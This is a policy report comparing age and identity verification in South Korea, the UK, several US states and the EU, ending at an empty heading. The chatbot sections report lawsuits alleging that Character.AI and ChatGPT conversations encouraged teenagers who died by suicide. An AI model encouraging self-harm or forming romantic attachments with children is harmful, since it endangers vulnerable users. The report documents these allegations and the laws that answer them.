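The identity-checking infrastructure outlasted the mandate, largely because it never depended on the mandate alone. The i-PIN service, which lets people prove their identity online without giving websites their resident registration number, began in 2005. In 2011 the regulator approved three credit bureaus to run it as official identity agencies. The three mobile phone companies joined them in January 2013, five months after the ruling. By the end of 2024 there were 24 agencies, including card companies and banks, according to the KISA briefing. The regulator announced plans for another round of approvals in April 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *방미통위, ‘본인확인기관’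 신규 지정 개시* (2026).

The ban on collecting resident registration numbers gave these agencies more work. Most websites may no longer ask for the number, so a site that needs to identify a user sends them to an agency that is allowed to hold it. Users most often verify their identity by phone. The phone company confirms who they are with a one-time code or through an app, which it can do because it must identify everyone who signs a contract. The Constitutional Court upheld that requirement too, in its *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Mobile Communications Services* (2019).

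Some websites use the agencies because another law requires them to check names or ages, as South Korea's game industry law does for online games. But companies evidently find the checks useful even where no law requires them. KISA says in a brochure that most online services have adopted identity verification because it is reliable and because building their own system is difficult.

Along with the result of a check, the agencies send the website an 88-byte code called "connecting information". They calculate it from the person's resident registration number in a way that nobody should be able to reverse. But each number produces only one code, so two companies that hold a person's code can tell that they share a customer. The rules let companies pass codes to each other only briefly for matching, and the recipient must normally delete the code afterwards.

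Since 2020 the government has allowed new uses for these codes under temporary permits, such as delivering official notices to people's phones and combining their financial records in one app. To send a notice, a public body that holds resident registration numbers has them converted into codes, and a messaging company matches the codes to its own users. The Korea Communications Commission and KISA's *연계정보 처리 및 안전조치 등에 관한 안내서* (2025), a guide to the codes, acknowledges that the law on them used to be somewhat unclear. In January 2024 parliament passed a law setting out when agencies may create and use the codes. It allowed some uses without the person's consent and set a penalty of up to five years in prison for violations. By Koops's definition, the early permits look more like function creep than the openly enacted 2024 law does.

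South Koreans are probably safer from another breach like the one in 2011, since far fewer companies are now allowed to hold their resident registration numbers. The remaining risk is mainly a breach at the agencies. KISA advises them not to store the codes in their verification systems, because if the codes leaked together with the resident registration numbers, the country might have to replace every code.

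## UK age checks, from pornography sites to the wider web

The UK government dropped its first law on online age checks in 2019, before any website had to comply with it. The law that replaced it, the Online Safety Act 2023, covers far more of the internet. In December 2026 ministers moved to extend age checks again, to most of the big social media platforms.

### The pornography scheme that never started

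Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 required pornography websites to keep out under-18s. It also allowed the government to appoint a regulator (O'Dell, 2019), and the government chose the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films their age ratings. According to PoliticsHome's *Ministers shelve controversial 'porn block' plans after series of delays*, commercial sites without "robust" checks would have faced a UK-wide ban, and payment companies might have come under pressure to stop serving them.

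The government planned to start the age checks in April 2018 but repeatedly delayed them, according to Scottish Legal News' *Controversial law on age verification for adult content abandoned*. Privacy advocates criticised the scheme. UK Parliament's *Minister questioned on the future of age verification for online pornography* (2019) records that others thought people could too easily get around it with a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country.

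In October 2019 the minister responsible, Nicky Morgan, announced that Part 3 would never take effect. She explained in *2019 Statement on Online Harms* that the government could protect children more coherently through its wider plans for regulating the internet, which would also deliver the aims of the 2017 act. The BBFC (2019) said it had all its systems in place. Ministers therefore still supported age checks when they dropped the scheme, and they went on to write a law covering many kinds of website instead of only one.

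### What the Online Safety Act requires

The act has two main sets of age-check duties, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Since January 2025, services that publish pornography themselves have had to use "highly effective" age assurance. The second set began on 25 July 2025 and covers services where people see what other users post, if children are likely to use them. These include social media, forums, dating apps, messaging services and pornography sites that host users' videos.

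Such services must prevent children from encountering pornography and content on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The act requires age checks for this only if a service allows at least one of those kinds of content. Ofcom's code of practice also recommends checks where a service bans the content but can't currently remove it, and in some cases where a service allows bullying, violent or hateful posts. Even a forum with no pornography can therefore come under pressure to check ages.

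Search engines must minimise children's exposure to harmful content but don't have to use highly effective age checks. The act also sets no minimum age for social media, as Ofcom tells parents on its website.

For Ofcom, a highly effective method must meet four criteria: it must be technically accurate, robust in real conditions, reliable and fair to different groups of people. Ofcom lists seven methods that can qualify:

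- matching a photo ID to the user's face
- estimating age from a face
- asking the user's bank
- asking the user's mobile network
- checking a credit card
- estimating age from the use of an email address
- using a digital identity service, which can let people reuse one check on several sites

Ticking a box to say "I am 18" doesn't count as an age check. Age estimates from faces are least reliable near the age limit, so Ofcom also wants services to set a higher "challenge age", such as 25. Anyone who looks younger than that must prove their age in a second way.

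Most people who pass these checks on pornography sites don't show an identity document. In Ofcom's sample, facial age estimation made up 68% of completed checks on those sites between July and November 2025, and digital identity services made up 2%. The median cost to a service was about 6p per check, so price alone is unlikely to stop large companies from adding them.

### How the checks spread beyond pornography

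Ofcom collected data from 32 services: 19 for pornography, nine for social media and four for dating. These services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. The sample isn't representative, and the same person may appear several times, but it shows how quickly checks became common. By early 2026, Ofcom (2026) had also reported new checks on gaming and messaging services.

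Five of the nine social media companies checked users' ages only when they tried to open adult content or features. The other four asked users to state their age, then used software to infer from their behaviour whether they were adults. These four said inferring age let them avoid collecting large numbers of identity documents from young people.

Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these inference systems. In *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), it announced an investigation into TikTok and told companies that rely on inference to switch to a listed method or prove that theirs works. It also suggests that services consider repeating checks, since many check each user only once. These steps would make age checks more intrusive without changing their purpose, much like the surveillance powers Naarttijärvi described.

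### Whether the checks keep children out

All ten of the most popular pornography sites in the UK now check ages. Among the top 100, the number with checks rose from 41 in August 2025 to 77 in January 2026, then fell to 64 in June, by which time another ten were blocking UK users. Ofcom attributes the fall to sites without checks becoming popular enough to enter the top 100, so the count depends on where people go as well as which sites comply. It also leaves out the great majority of adult sites. Ofcom found that at most a quarter of lower-traffic services had checks, compared with around 90% of higher-traffic ones.

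Ofcom had opened investigations into 88 adult services by July 2026, and 73% of them had added age checks or blocked UK users. It had also fined seven companies a total of about £4.4 million.

Similarweb, an analytics company, estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. In a comparison of 58 pornography sites, traffic fell sharply at those with checks and stayed broadly stable at those without. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. But these estimates can't separate children from adults, and they miss people who had already turned on a VPN. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography since the checks began, so adults may account for much of the fall.

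The best evidence on younger children comes from software installed for Ofcom on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14. It recorded each child's site visits for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% of the children, or roughly 56, opened a pornography site. Half of them opened only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted under 30 seconds. A child could visit a site and see only a request for proof of age, so 8% overstates how many children saw pornography.

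Five of the children had also visited pornography sites during an earlier round of the study. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight after the site introduced checks. But one 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub went on to visit 25 different sites. Five children are too few to show a national trend, and the study didn't cover older teenagers. Still, the results fit Ofcom's conclusion that checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector.

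The results for social media are weaker. Ofcom asked children aged 11 to 17 whether they had seen any harmful content in the previous four weeks, and 70% said yes before the July duties, compared with 73% afterwards. Children may misremember, but Ofcom asked about the same kinds of content both times, so the lack of improvement is probably real. However, the share who had seen something that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%. Age checks could explain only part of either result, because children's feeds also depend on how well companies find harmful posts and whether their algorithms recommend those posts.

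Among children who recalled being asked their age, Ofcom found that the share who encountered highly effective checks rose from 25% to 43%. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 51% of children on popular services had been asked. Together, these figures suggest that only around a fifth of children on these services had met a highly effective check.

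### Why ministers left VPNs alone

Daily use of VPN apps in the UK rose from about 1.2 million people before July 2025 to 2.2 million in Ofcom's latest estimate. The estimate doesn't show who the new users are or why they want a VPN.

In July 2026 the government decided not to ban VPNs or set an age limit on them, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). Stan reported in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (2026) that the government's own research had found children using VPNs for privacy rather than to dodge age checks.

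Ofcom's figures support the decision less clearly than that suggests. In its March 2026 survey, 25% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. That 5% is a fifth of the VPN users, and some children may not have admitted to it. In a separate survey of people who had viewed pornography online, 87% of the 16- and 17-year-olds who still did so had used a VPN at some point, though not necessarily to view pornography.

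Even so, an age limit on VPNs would have significantly extended age checks. Adults would have had to prove their age to obtain a tool that many use for privacy, and children often don't need a VPN to reach a site that doesn't check ages. Internet Matters, a child-safety organisation, found that only 7% of children who had got around an age check had used a VPN to do it.

### The Discord breach

A service can end up holding identity documents even if most of its users never submit one. Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, asked users it had flagged as underage to prove otherwise by sending a photo of their government ID, according to Windows Central's *Hackers infiltrate Discord’s ID checks, and it's bad news*. Discord says that 5CA, an outside customer-support company, used these images to review appeals.

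On 3 October 2025, Discord announced that hackers had compromised a customer-support provider. Five days later, it said the breach may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users worldwide, SecurityWeek reported. The hackers also obtained names, email addresses, billing information, IP addresses and messages with support staff. The breach affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams.

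The companies disagree about who was responsible. Discord said this was "not a breach of Discord" but of 5CA, according to Fortune (2026). 5CA denied that its systems had been hacked or that it handled government IDs for Discord, though it acknowledged that human error might have played a part. The hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million ID photos and data on 5.5 million users, according to the VPN company Proton. Discord said it would not reward them. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were demanding money, but the figure of 70,000 comes from Discord, which also has an interest in how large the breach appears.

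Proton says Discord collected the IDs to comply with the UK's new rules. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the 70,000 users were spread around the world and the breach came less than three months after the July duties began. But the UK rules make such collection more likely, because Ofcom wants services to let people appeal when a check gets their age wrong, and an ID is an obvious way to settle an appeal. Even a service that deletes every face scan within seconds can accumulate copies of passports in its support inbox.

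The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents vendors, told Ofcom that the breached system was never designed for such sensitive data, and that collecting less would have reduced the damage. Discord has since announced that it expects to recognise most adults from their device, their activity and the age of their account, according to the EFF article *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*. Everyone else must scan their face or send ID to an outside vendor, or accept the restrictions on teenagers' accounts. Discord also tested Persona's checks on a small number of users, whose information could be stored for up to seven days.

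This should mean that fewer people have to show passports, but also that their behaviour is analysed more. It may not last in the UK, because the government expects its under-16 ban to cover Discord, and Ofcom says age inference won't be good enough to enforce the ban.

### New limits for under-16s and chatbots

The legal basis for the ban is the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which lets ministers use regulations to restrict children's access to online services or to particular features. The government consulted from March to May 2026 and announced the ban in June. It laid the first regulations before Parliament on 8 December, according to *Childhood first* (2026), a press release from the culture department (DCMS).

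| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age checks for pornography and the other most harmful content | In force since 2025 |
| Ban on social media accounts for under-16s | Regulations laid; due to apply from 26 May 2027 |
| Limits on livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s, including in games | Government has promised regulations by May 2027 |
| Overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds, which they can turn off | Government has promised regulations by May 2027 |
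| Ban on sexual chatbots for under-18s, and compulsory breaks on chatbots | Announced in June and July 2026 |
| Ban or age limit on VPNs | Government decided against it in July 2026 |

The social media ban will apply to platforms that show users other people's posts and have either an infinite feed or features such as likes and recommendation algorithms. The government expects these to include YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, X and Reddit, and Ofcom will publish the full list in May. Messaging apps are exempt. Companies that don't enforce the ban could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026).

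A ban on under-16s requires platforms to identify who is over 16. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults won't need a new check because they have had an account for more than 16 years, have a credit card attached to it, or use an email address that another service has already verified. Young adults are less likely to meet those conditions, so they will probably have to complete more of the face scans and document checks.

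Rules for chatbots are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the government promised to close a gap that left chatbots outside key parts of the Online Safety Act, according to Geo News' *What new AI rules has UK PM Keir Starmer announced*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expects stricter treatment of chatbot companies after two acts passed in April. The government's plans, in DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual content and require other chatbots to withhold sexual role-play from children. Children could still use general chatbots, but companies would need some way to tell which users are children to switch off a feature only for them. The rules would therefore give chatbot companies a legal reason to check ages.

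These extensions are weak examples of function creep in Koops's sense, because the government has announced and consulted on them. Extending the checks from pornography to other harmful content took a new act of Parliament. Further extensions will be easier, because ministers can now add services or features through regulations, which Parliament can reject but normally can't amend.

### The arguments over wider checks

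The government argues that platforms expose children to predators, harmful posts and designs that keep them scrolling. Nine in ten parents who answered its consultation supported the ban, though people with strong views are more likely to respond. Child-safety groups mostly criticise weak enforcement. The UK Safer Internet Centre told Ofcom that harmful content persists on platforms with poor age checks, and Internet Matters says the new limits will work only if they cover the right services. The Liberal Democrats' Anna Sabine warned that children might move to smaller, more harmful platforms, which has already happened to some extent with pornography.

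Privacy and free-speech groups object to the checks themselves. The *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* from EFF, a US digital rights organisation, argues that "age verification is really identity verification" and that data breaches are inevitable. The first claim is too broad for the UK, where most checks on pornography sites estimate age from a face and don't require a name. It is more accurate for people whose age the software misjudges, because they may have to show an identity document instead. EFF says these errors are more common for people with darker skin, and for some trans and disabled people.

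EFF has a stronger case when it says users can't confirm that a company has deleted their data. Services told Ofcom they keep little data. One pornography company's vendor holds face images and documents for up to an hour, while one social media service generally keeps data for 72 hours and never more than 30 days. These are the companies' own accounts. Ofcom says services must vet their vendors' data protection carefully.

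EFF also warns that vague definitions of harm lead platforms to restrict lawful speech. It links to a 404 Media report that UK users had to provide a selfie or photo ID to view a Reddit forum of war footage from Ukraine. The UK rules interfere less with speech than South Korea's did, because they mostly restrict what people can see and don't require them to give a name before posting. But a reader who refuses a check loses access to news as well as pornography, and platforms that face large fines have good reason to restrict too much.

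Ofcom now wants search engines, app stores and operating systems to help close the gaps in age checks. In its test searches for pornography, a third of first-page results on Google and over half on Bing led to sites without protections. Checking age once on a phone could spare people from sending documents to dozens of websites, but someone who failed or refused that check could lose access to all of them.

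## US age laws for app stores, operating systems and chatbots

Several US states have already passed laws that make app stores or operating systems help check ages, as Ofcom would like in the UK. The first state laws, beginning with Louisiana's in January 2023, required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Later laws moved the check to the app store or the phone's operating system, and in September 2026 California required chatbot and social media companies to use the age entered on the phone.

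| State law | How companies establish age | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana and Texas pornography laws | Each site checks its visitors, by ID or another reasonable method | In force; the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025 |
| Texas app-store law (SB 2420) | The app store verifies every user | Courts let Texas enforce it during an appeal (May and July 2026) |
| Utah and Louisiana app-store laws | Similar to Texas | Passed, but not yet in effect in July 2026 |
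| California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) | An adult enters the user's age when setting up a device | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California's first chatbot law (SB 243) | No check; some duties apply only to users the company knows are minors | In force since January 2026 |
| California's second chatbot law (SB 1119) | The device's age signal, or treat everyone as a child | Signed on 10 September 2026; most duties start on 1 July 2027 |
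| California's social media law (AB 1709) | The device's age signal | Signed on 10 September 2026; due to start in January 2027; companies sued in November |

### The Supreme Court and pornography sites

Texas passed its pornography law, HB 1181, in 2023. It covers commercial websites where more than a third of the content is "sexual material harmful to minors", according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. Sites can verify age by checking government ID or using another reasonable method, and may not keep the identifying information.

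The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, challenged the law in court. A federal judge ruled against it, partly because Texas had more effective and less restrictive ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. An appeals court then upheld the age checks but not the health warnings that Texas wanted sites to display. On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton.

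The outcome of the case depended on which test courts should apply. Under strict scrutiny, a government must have a compelling reason to restrict speech and must use the least restrictive way of doing so, and most laws fail this test. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important reason and a law that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary, but the law can survive even if a less restrictive option exists. In 2004 the Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on sexually explicit websites and found it likely unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

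In Paxton the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the Texas law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults". In this view, adults' right to see the material does not include a right to avoid proving their age. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent argued that the law burdens adults directly, based on what they want to read or watch. According to the Federalist Society, the dissent cited four earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws.

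The choice of legal test matters for privacy. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rule largely because the state had less intrusive options, an argument that carries much less weight under intermediate scrutiny. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025) that the decision does too little to push legislatures towards methods that protect privacy. Most state laws require only a "commercially reasonable" method, as Bloomberg Government reported, and their provisions on accuracy and security vary widely.

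Paxton doesn't settle whether a state can require age checks for things other than pornography. The majority's argument depends on minors having no right to see the pornography in question, but minors do have a right to most of what is in an app store and most of what a chatbot writes.

### Where people went instead

David Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to study the effects of the pornography laws. Their method, synthetic control, compares searches in a state that passed a law with a weighted average of states without one, weighted to closely match the first state's past searches. Any gap that opens once the law starts is the estimated effect. The team registered its plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many assumptions, so the result doesn't depend on one convenient choice.

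Three months after the laws took effect, searches were down 51% for the largest site that complied and up 48.1% for the largest site that didn't. Searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left one site went to the other. The data also don't distinguish teenagers from adults. Pornhub, the compliant site, responded to most of these laws by blocking the whole state. Much of the 51% probably came from those blocks rather than from visitors refusing a check. Still, Ofcom's traffic figures show that sites without checks gained visitors in the UK too.

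A check in the app store is harder to avoid by switching to a competitor, since most people get their apps from Apple or Google. But it wouldn't have stopped the switching that Lang and colleagues measured, because people mostly reach pornography sites through a browser.

### Texas moves the check to the app store

Texas's SB 2420 makes app stores verify every user's age, even when an adult only wants a weather app. Stores must also get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must state which of four age groups their app suits.

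Texas's app age verification law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025. He compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door and require parental consent before a teenager could enter, according to Cobler and Nguyen's *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (2026). In late May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the state enforce the law during the appeal. It thought Texas would probably show that Pitman had been wrong, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July and gave no reasons.

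Neither order is a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional, and the Fifth Circuit scheduled an expedited hearing for early August. The temporary orders still matter because if app stores verify millions of people while the case continues, a later victory for the challengers won't undo those identity checks.

### How California's age signal works

California took a different approach in the Digital Age Assurance Act, or AB 1043, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Large technology companies supported it, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, which also links the move away from checks on individual sites to data risks like those in the Discord breach. The act requires no ID upload or face scan. A second act, AB 1856, amended it in September 2026, before it had taken effect. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking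 service, reproduces the final text, under which the signal works like this:

1. When someone sets up a device with an account, the operating system asks an adult for the age or birth date of the device's main user. For devices set up before 2027, companies have until July 2027 to provide a way to enter it.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
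3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The operating system or store sends the bracket, and no more information than the act requires.
5. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. A developer with clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong must go by that information instead.

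This is declared age, although both 2026 laws that use it treat it as a way to determine or verify age. Nobody checks the birth date against a document or a face. A parent can enter a false date, and a 15-year-old who sets up a phone alone can claim to be an adult. Ofcom wouldn't accept this as highly effective age assurance.

The signal does solve a different problem, which is that companies benefit from not knowing users' ages. Under the federal children's privacy law, a service can generally take a user's word that they are 13 or older, as Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains. California still relies on someone's word, but that person is meant to be an adult and gives it once per device. Companies can't later claim they didn't know the user's age. Violations cost up to $2,500 per affected child if negligent and $7,500 if intentional. Companies that make a good-faith effort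 aren't liable when the signal is wrong, so they have little reason under this act to demand ID as well.

The act contains some protection against function creep. Developers can't share the signal for purposes the act doesn't require, and nobody may request it unless the act "or any other applicable law" requires them to. That last phrase allows other laws to add new uses. On the day Newsom signed this restriction, he also signed two laws that require companies to use the signal, one for chatbots and one for social media. The amendments also removed a definition under which the "user" was always a child. Legislators did all this openly, but the changes show how quickly a shared check gains new uses, in this case before it had even started.

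The bracket can also reveal roughly when someone was born, because the act lets apps request the signal again from time to time and an app may see a user move from "16 to 17" to "18 and over". Alexis Hancock of EFF raised the same problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Transformer's article, Hancock asked what would stop a company from noting that someone who was under 18 last week is now an adult, and adding that to a profile. California bans some uses of the signal, but outsiders would find it hard to notice this kind of breach.

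### The deaths behind the chatbot laws

Megan Garcia's son died by suicide at 14. He had spent months messaging a chatbot made by Character.AI, a company that lets people talk to fictional characters. Garcia sued the company in 2024. In September 2025 she asked a Senate subcommittee for "proper age verification" to keep everyone under 18 off such services. Character.AI agreed to settle the lawsuit in January 2026.

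In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT's conversational warmth had encouraged him, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025).

California passed SB 243 that autumn. It requires companies with companion chatbots, meaning those that can hold humanlike conversations and meet a user's social needs, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For minors, companies must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind users to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). But these duties apply only if the company knows a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

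Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same year. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he said he wanted to protect children without a rule that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, later backed a ballot measure on chatbots but paused it in favour of legislation. SB 1119 built on their proposal, and OpenAI supported it.

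### What SB 1119 and AB 1709 require

Under SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, chatbot companies must either find out users' ages from the device's signal or apply the main protections for children to everybody. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. By default, a child can use a chatbot for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, and push notifications and memory of past conversations are off. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious.

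The second option avoids age checks, but few companies are likely to choose it. They could lift the two-hour limit only for people they actually knew were adults, and paying customers would not tolerate the limit for long. The signal is a much easier way to learn that someone is an adult.

If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the final text of California's chatbot law requires the company either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct route to a crisis line. This is looser than the requirement reported by Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which was that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. After the company notifies a parent, or if it knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed, it must keep the relevant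 conversations for at least three years. This may help families find out what happened, but a law meant to protect children also creates lasting records of some of their most private conversations.

Intentional violations carry penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child, and children who are harmed can sue. Large companies will need independent safety audits from 2029. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's extra rules for known minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July.

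California's AB 1709 stops social media platforms from giving under-16s autoplay or feeds that recommend posts based on their past behaviour, though under-16s can keep accounts without these features. Newsom argued that parents "can't compete with the algorithms". Common Sense Media (2026), which co-sponsored the bill, said companies had engineered their products to hook children. EFF urged a veto because it thought the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it amounted to a social media ban for under-16s. Meta, TikTok and Google challenged the law in federal court in November, according to Lecher (2026).

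AB 1709 may also create more pressure than SB 1119 to back up the signal with stronger proof of age. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), platforms must use the signal "subject to any regulation" by the state's attorney general, who can also change which platforms the law covers. An attorney general who thought too many children were lying about their age might be able to require stronger proof without a new law. Platforms may ask for it anyway, since a knowing violation can cost them $50,000 per child.

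### Federal proposals and Florida's motion

The main federal proposals differ in how much proof of age they would require. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to use a "reasonable age verification process" for chatbot users. Companies could accept government ID or use any other "commercially reasonable method", but a typed birth date would not be enough. The bill as introduced covers people who already have accounts, so tens of millions of adults could have to prove their age to keep using a chatbot.

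The KIDS Act, a package of online-safety bills that a House committee approved in March 2026, would require less of chatbot companies. They would have to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and direct those in crisis to sources of help. A White House framework for AI legislation, published the same month, recommended age assurance for AI services that minors are likely to use, and gave a parent's attestation as an example. That is much closer to California's approach than to the GUARD Act's.

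Florida is seeking an age limit through the courts. On 28 September 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without outside guardrails. The state's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Perry (2026) reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that Uthmeier argues the company has admitted it can't regulate its own technology.

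The request is for a temporary injunction, so a judge could order OpenAI to exclude minors before any trial. California's legislature at least debated what kind of age check to require and limited what companies could do with the result. An injunction might contain no such limits, and OpenAI would have to decide how to tell who is a minor.

### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI already tries to estimate its users' ages. In September 2025, a few weeks after the Raine lawsuit, it announced that it would build an age-prediction system, which it launched in January 2026. The system bases its prediction on how long an account has existed, what times of day it is active, how the person uses ChatGPT over time and what age they gave.

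If the software judges that a user is probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts several kinds of content:

- graphic violence
- depictions of self-harm
- sexual, romantic or violent role-play
- viral challenges that could be dangerous
- material that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards

The user can still ask about homework and most other subjects. OpenAI also applies these restrictions when it isn't confident about someone's age. Adults the software mistakes for teenagers can remove the restrictions by taking a selfie or submitting a government ID through Persona.

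OpenAI's launch announcement gave no error rates. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be a serious gap in its protection of teenagers. The error rate may have improved since.

Mistaking adults for minors matters more for privacy than missing minors, because it gives adults a reason to submit a selfie or ID. If the software misjudged even 2% of 500 million adults, for example, 10 million would have to choose between a restricted chatbot and an age check. OpenAI could reduce this number by requiring more certainty before it treats someone as a minor, but it would then miss more actual minors.

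Age checks can also have a commercial purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, though the company later postponed the plan. Adults would have proved their age to get an extra feature, as well as to correct mistakes about their age.

### The arguments over age limits on chatbots

Supporters of age limits can point to a large number of people at risk. OpenAI said in October 2025 that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds of US teenagers have used a chatbot. Transformer infers that a significant number of teenagers discuss suicide with AI, which is very likely true. But the 0.15% covers users of all ages, and neither figure measures how often chatbots make things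 worse. Some teenagers may tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell anyone else, and get useful advice.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia, said AI companions should have a minimum age. Senator Marsha Blackburn compared age limits online to those in bars and strip clubs. Critics reply that a bouncer who glances at a driving licence doesn't keep a copy. Joe Mullin of EFF told Transformer that "there's no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive".

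Mullin's objection applies much more to the GUARD Act than to California's signal, which sends an app one of four age brackets and no name. But the signal protects privacy partly because it proves little about a user's age. A state that wants to stop determined teenagers from lying about their age will need documents, face scans or close analysis of people's behavior, all of which affect adults too.

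Chatbot companies can avoid some of this trade-off by changing how their product behaves for everyone. SB 243 already requires a suicide protocol for all users, and few adults would object if a chatbot also refused to encourage an eating disorder or claim to be human. Companies need to know a user's age mainly for rules that adults wouldn't accept, such as the two-hour limit. EFF would prefer a strong federal privacy law to age checks. Such a law could limit what companies do with teenagers' data, but by itself it wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving a suicidal teenager dangerous advice.

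## The EU app that proves age without giving a name

California's age signal protects privacy partly because nobody checks whether it is true. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, wants stronger proof of age that reveals just as little. It has published designs and code for an app that checks a user's age once against official records, then proves to websites only that the user is over 18. Related cryptography could let a website limit each person to one account, or ban someone, without identifying them.

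### From the passport to the website

According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Solution*, governments and private companies adapt the Commission's open-source code into their own apps, and users can choose between them. To set one up, a user proves their age to an issuer, such as a government agency or a bank. They can do this with a national electronic ID, a passport with a chip or an app that already has their details, or in person, such as at a post office.

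The issuer then sends the phone a batch of signed proofs. The European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* recommend 30 proofs per batch, valid for at most three months. Each proof states that the holder is over 18 and may not include a name, a date of birth or any other personal detail.

When a website asks for proof of age, the app shows the user which site is asking. The user approves with a PIN, face or fingerprint, and the app sends one proof. The site checks the issuer's signature against an EU list of approved issuers. It never contacts the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which sites the user visits.

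The issuer may still see a passport during set-up. Biometric Update described a demonstration in which the phone matched a passport to a video selfie and kept the data on the device. But the European Commission's *Threat Model*, which lists possible attacks and defences, rules out this method for real use because the phone's owner could manipulate the check and the issuer would have no independent evidence. An app that accepts passports therefore needs a server to help check the document and face. For people who set up the app with a passport, privacy depends partly on the issuer deleting the images, much as it does with Persona.

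The Commission calls the app a "mini wallet" because it shares technical specifications with the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which every member state is supposed to offer. The wallet will also hold documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records, so it can give a site a person's name as well as their age. Sites must register before requesting data from the wallet, but any site can request proof of age from the app. The Commission accepts this because a dishonest site would learn only that an anonymous visitor is over 18.

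### Why a signature can give someone away

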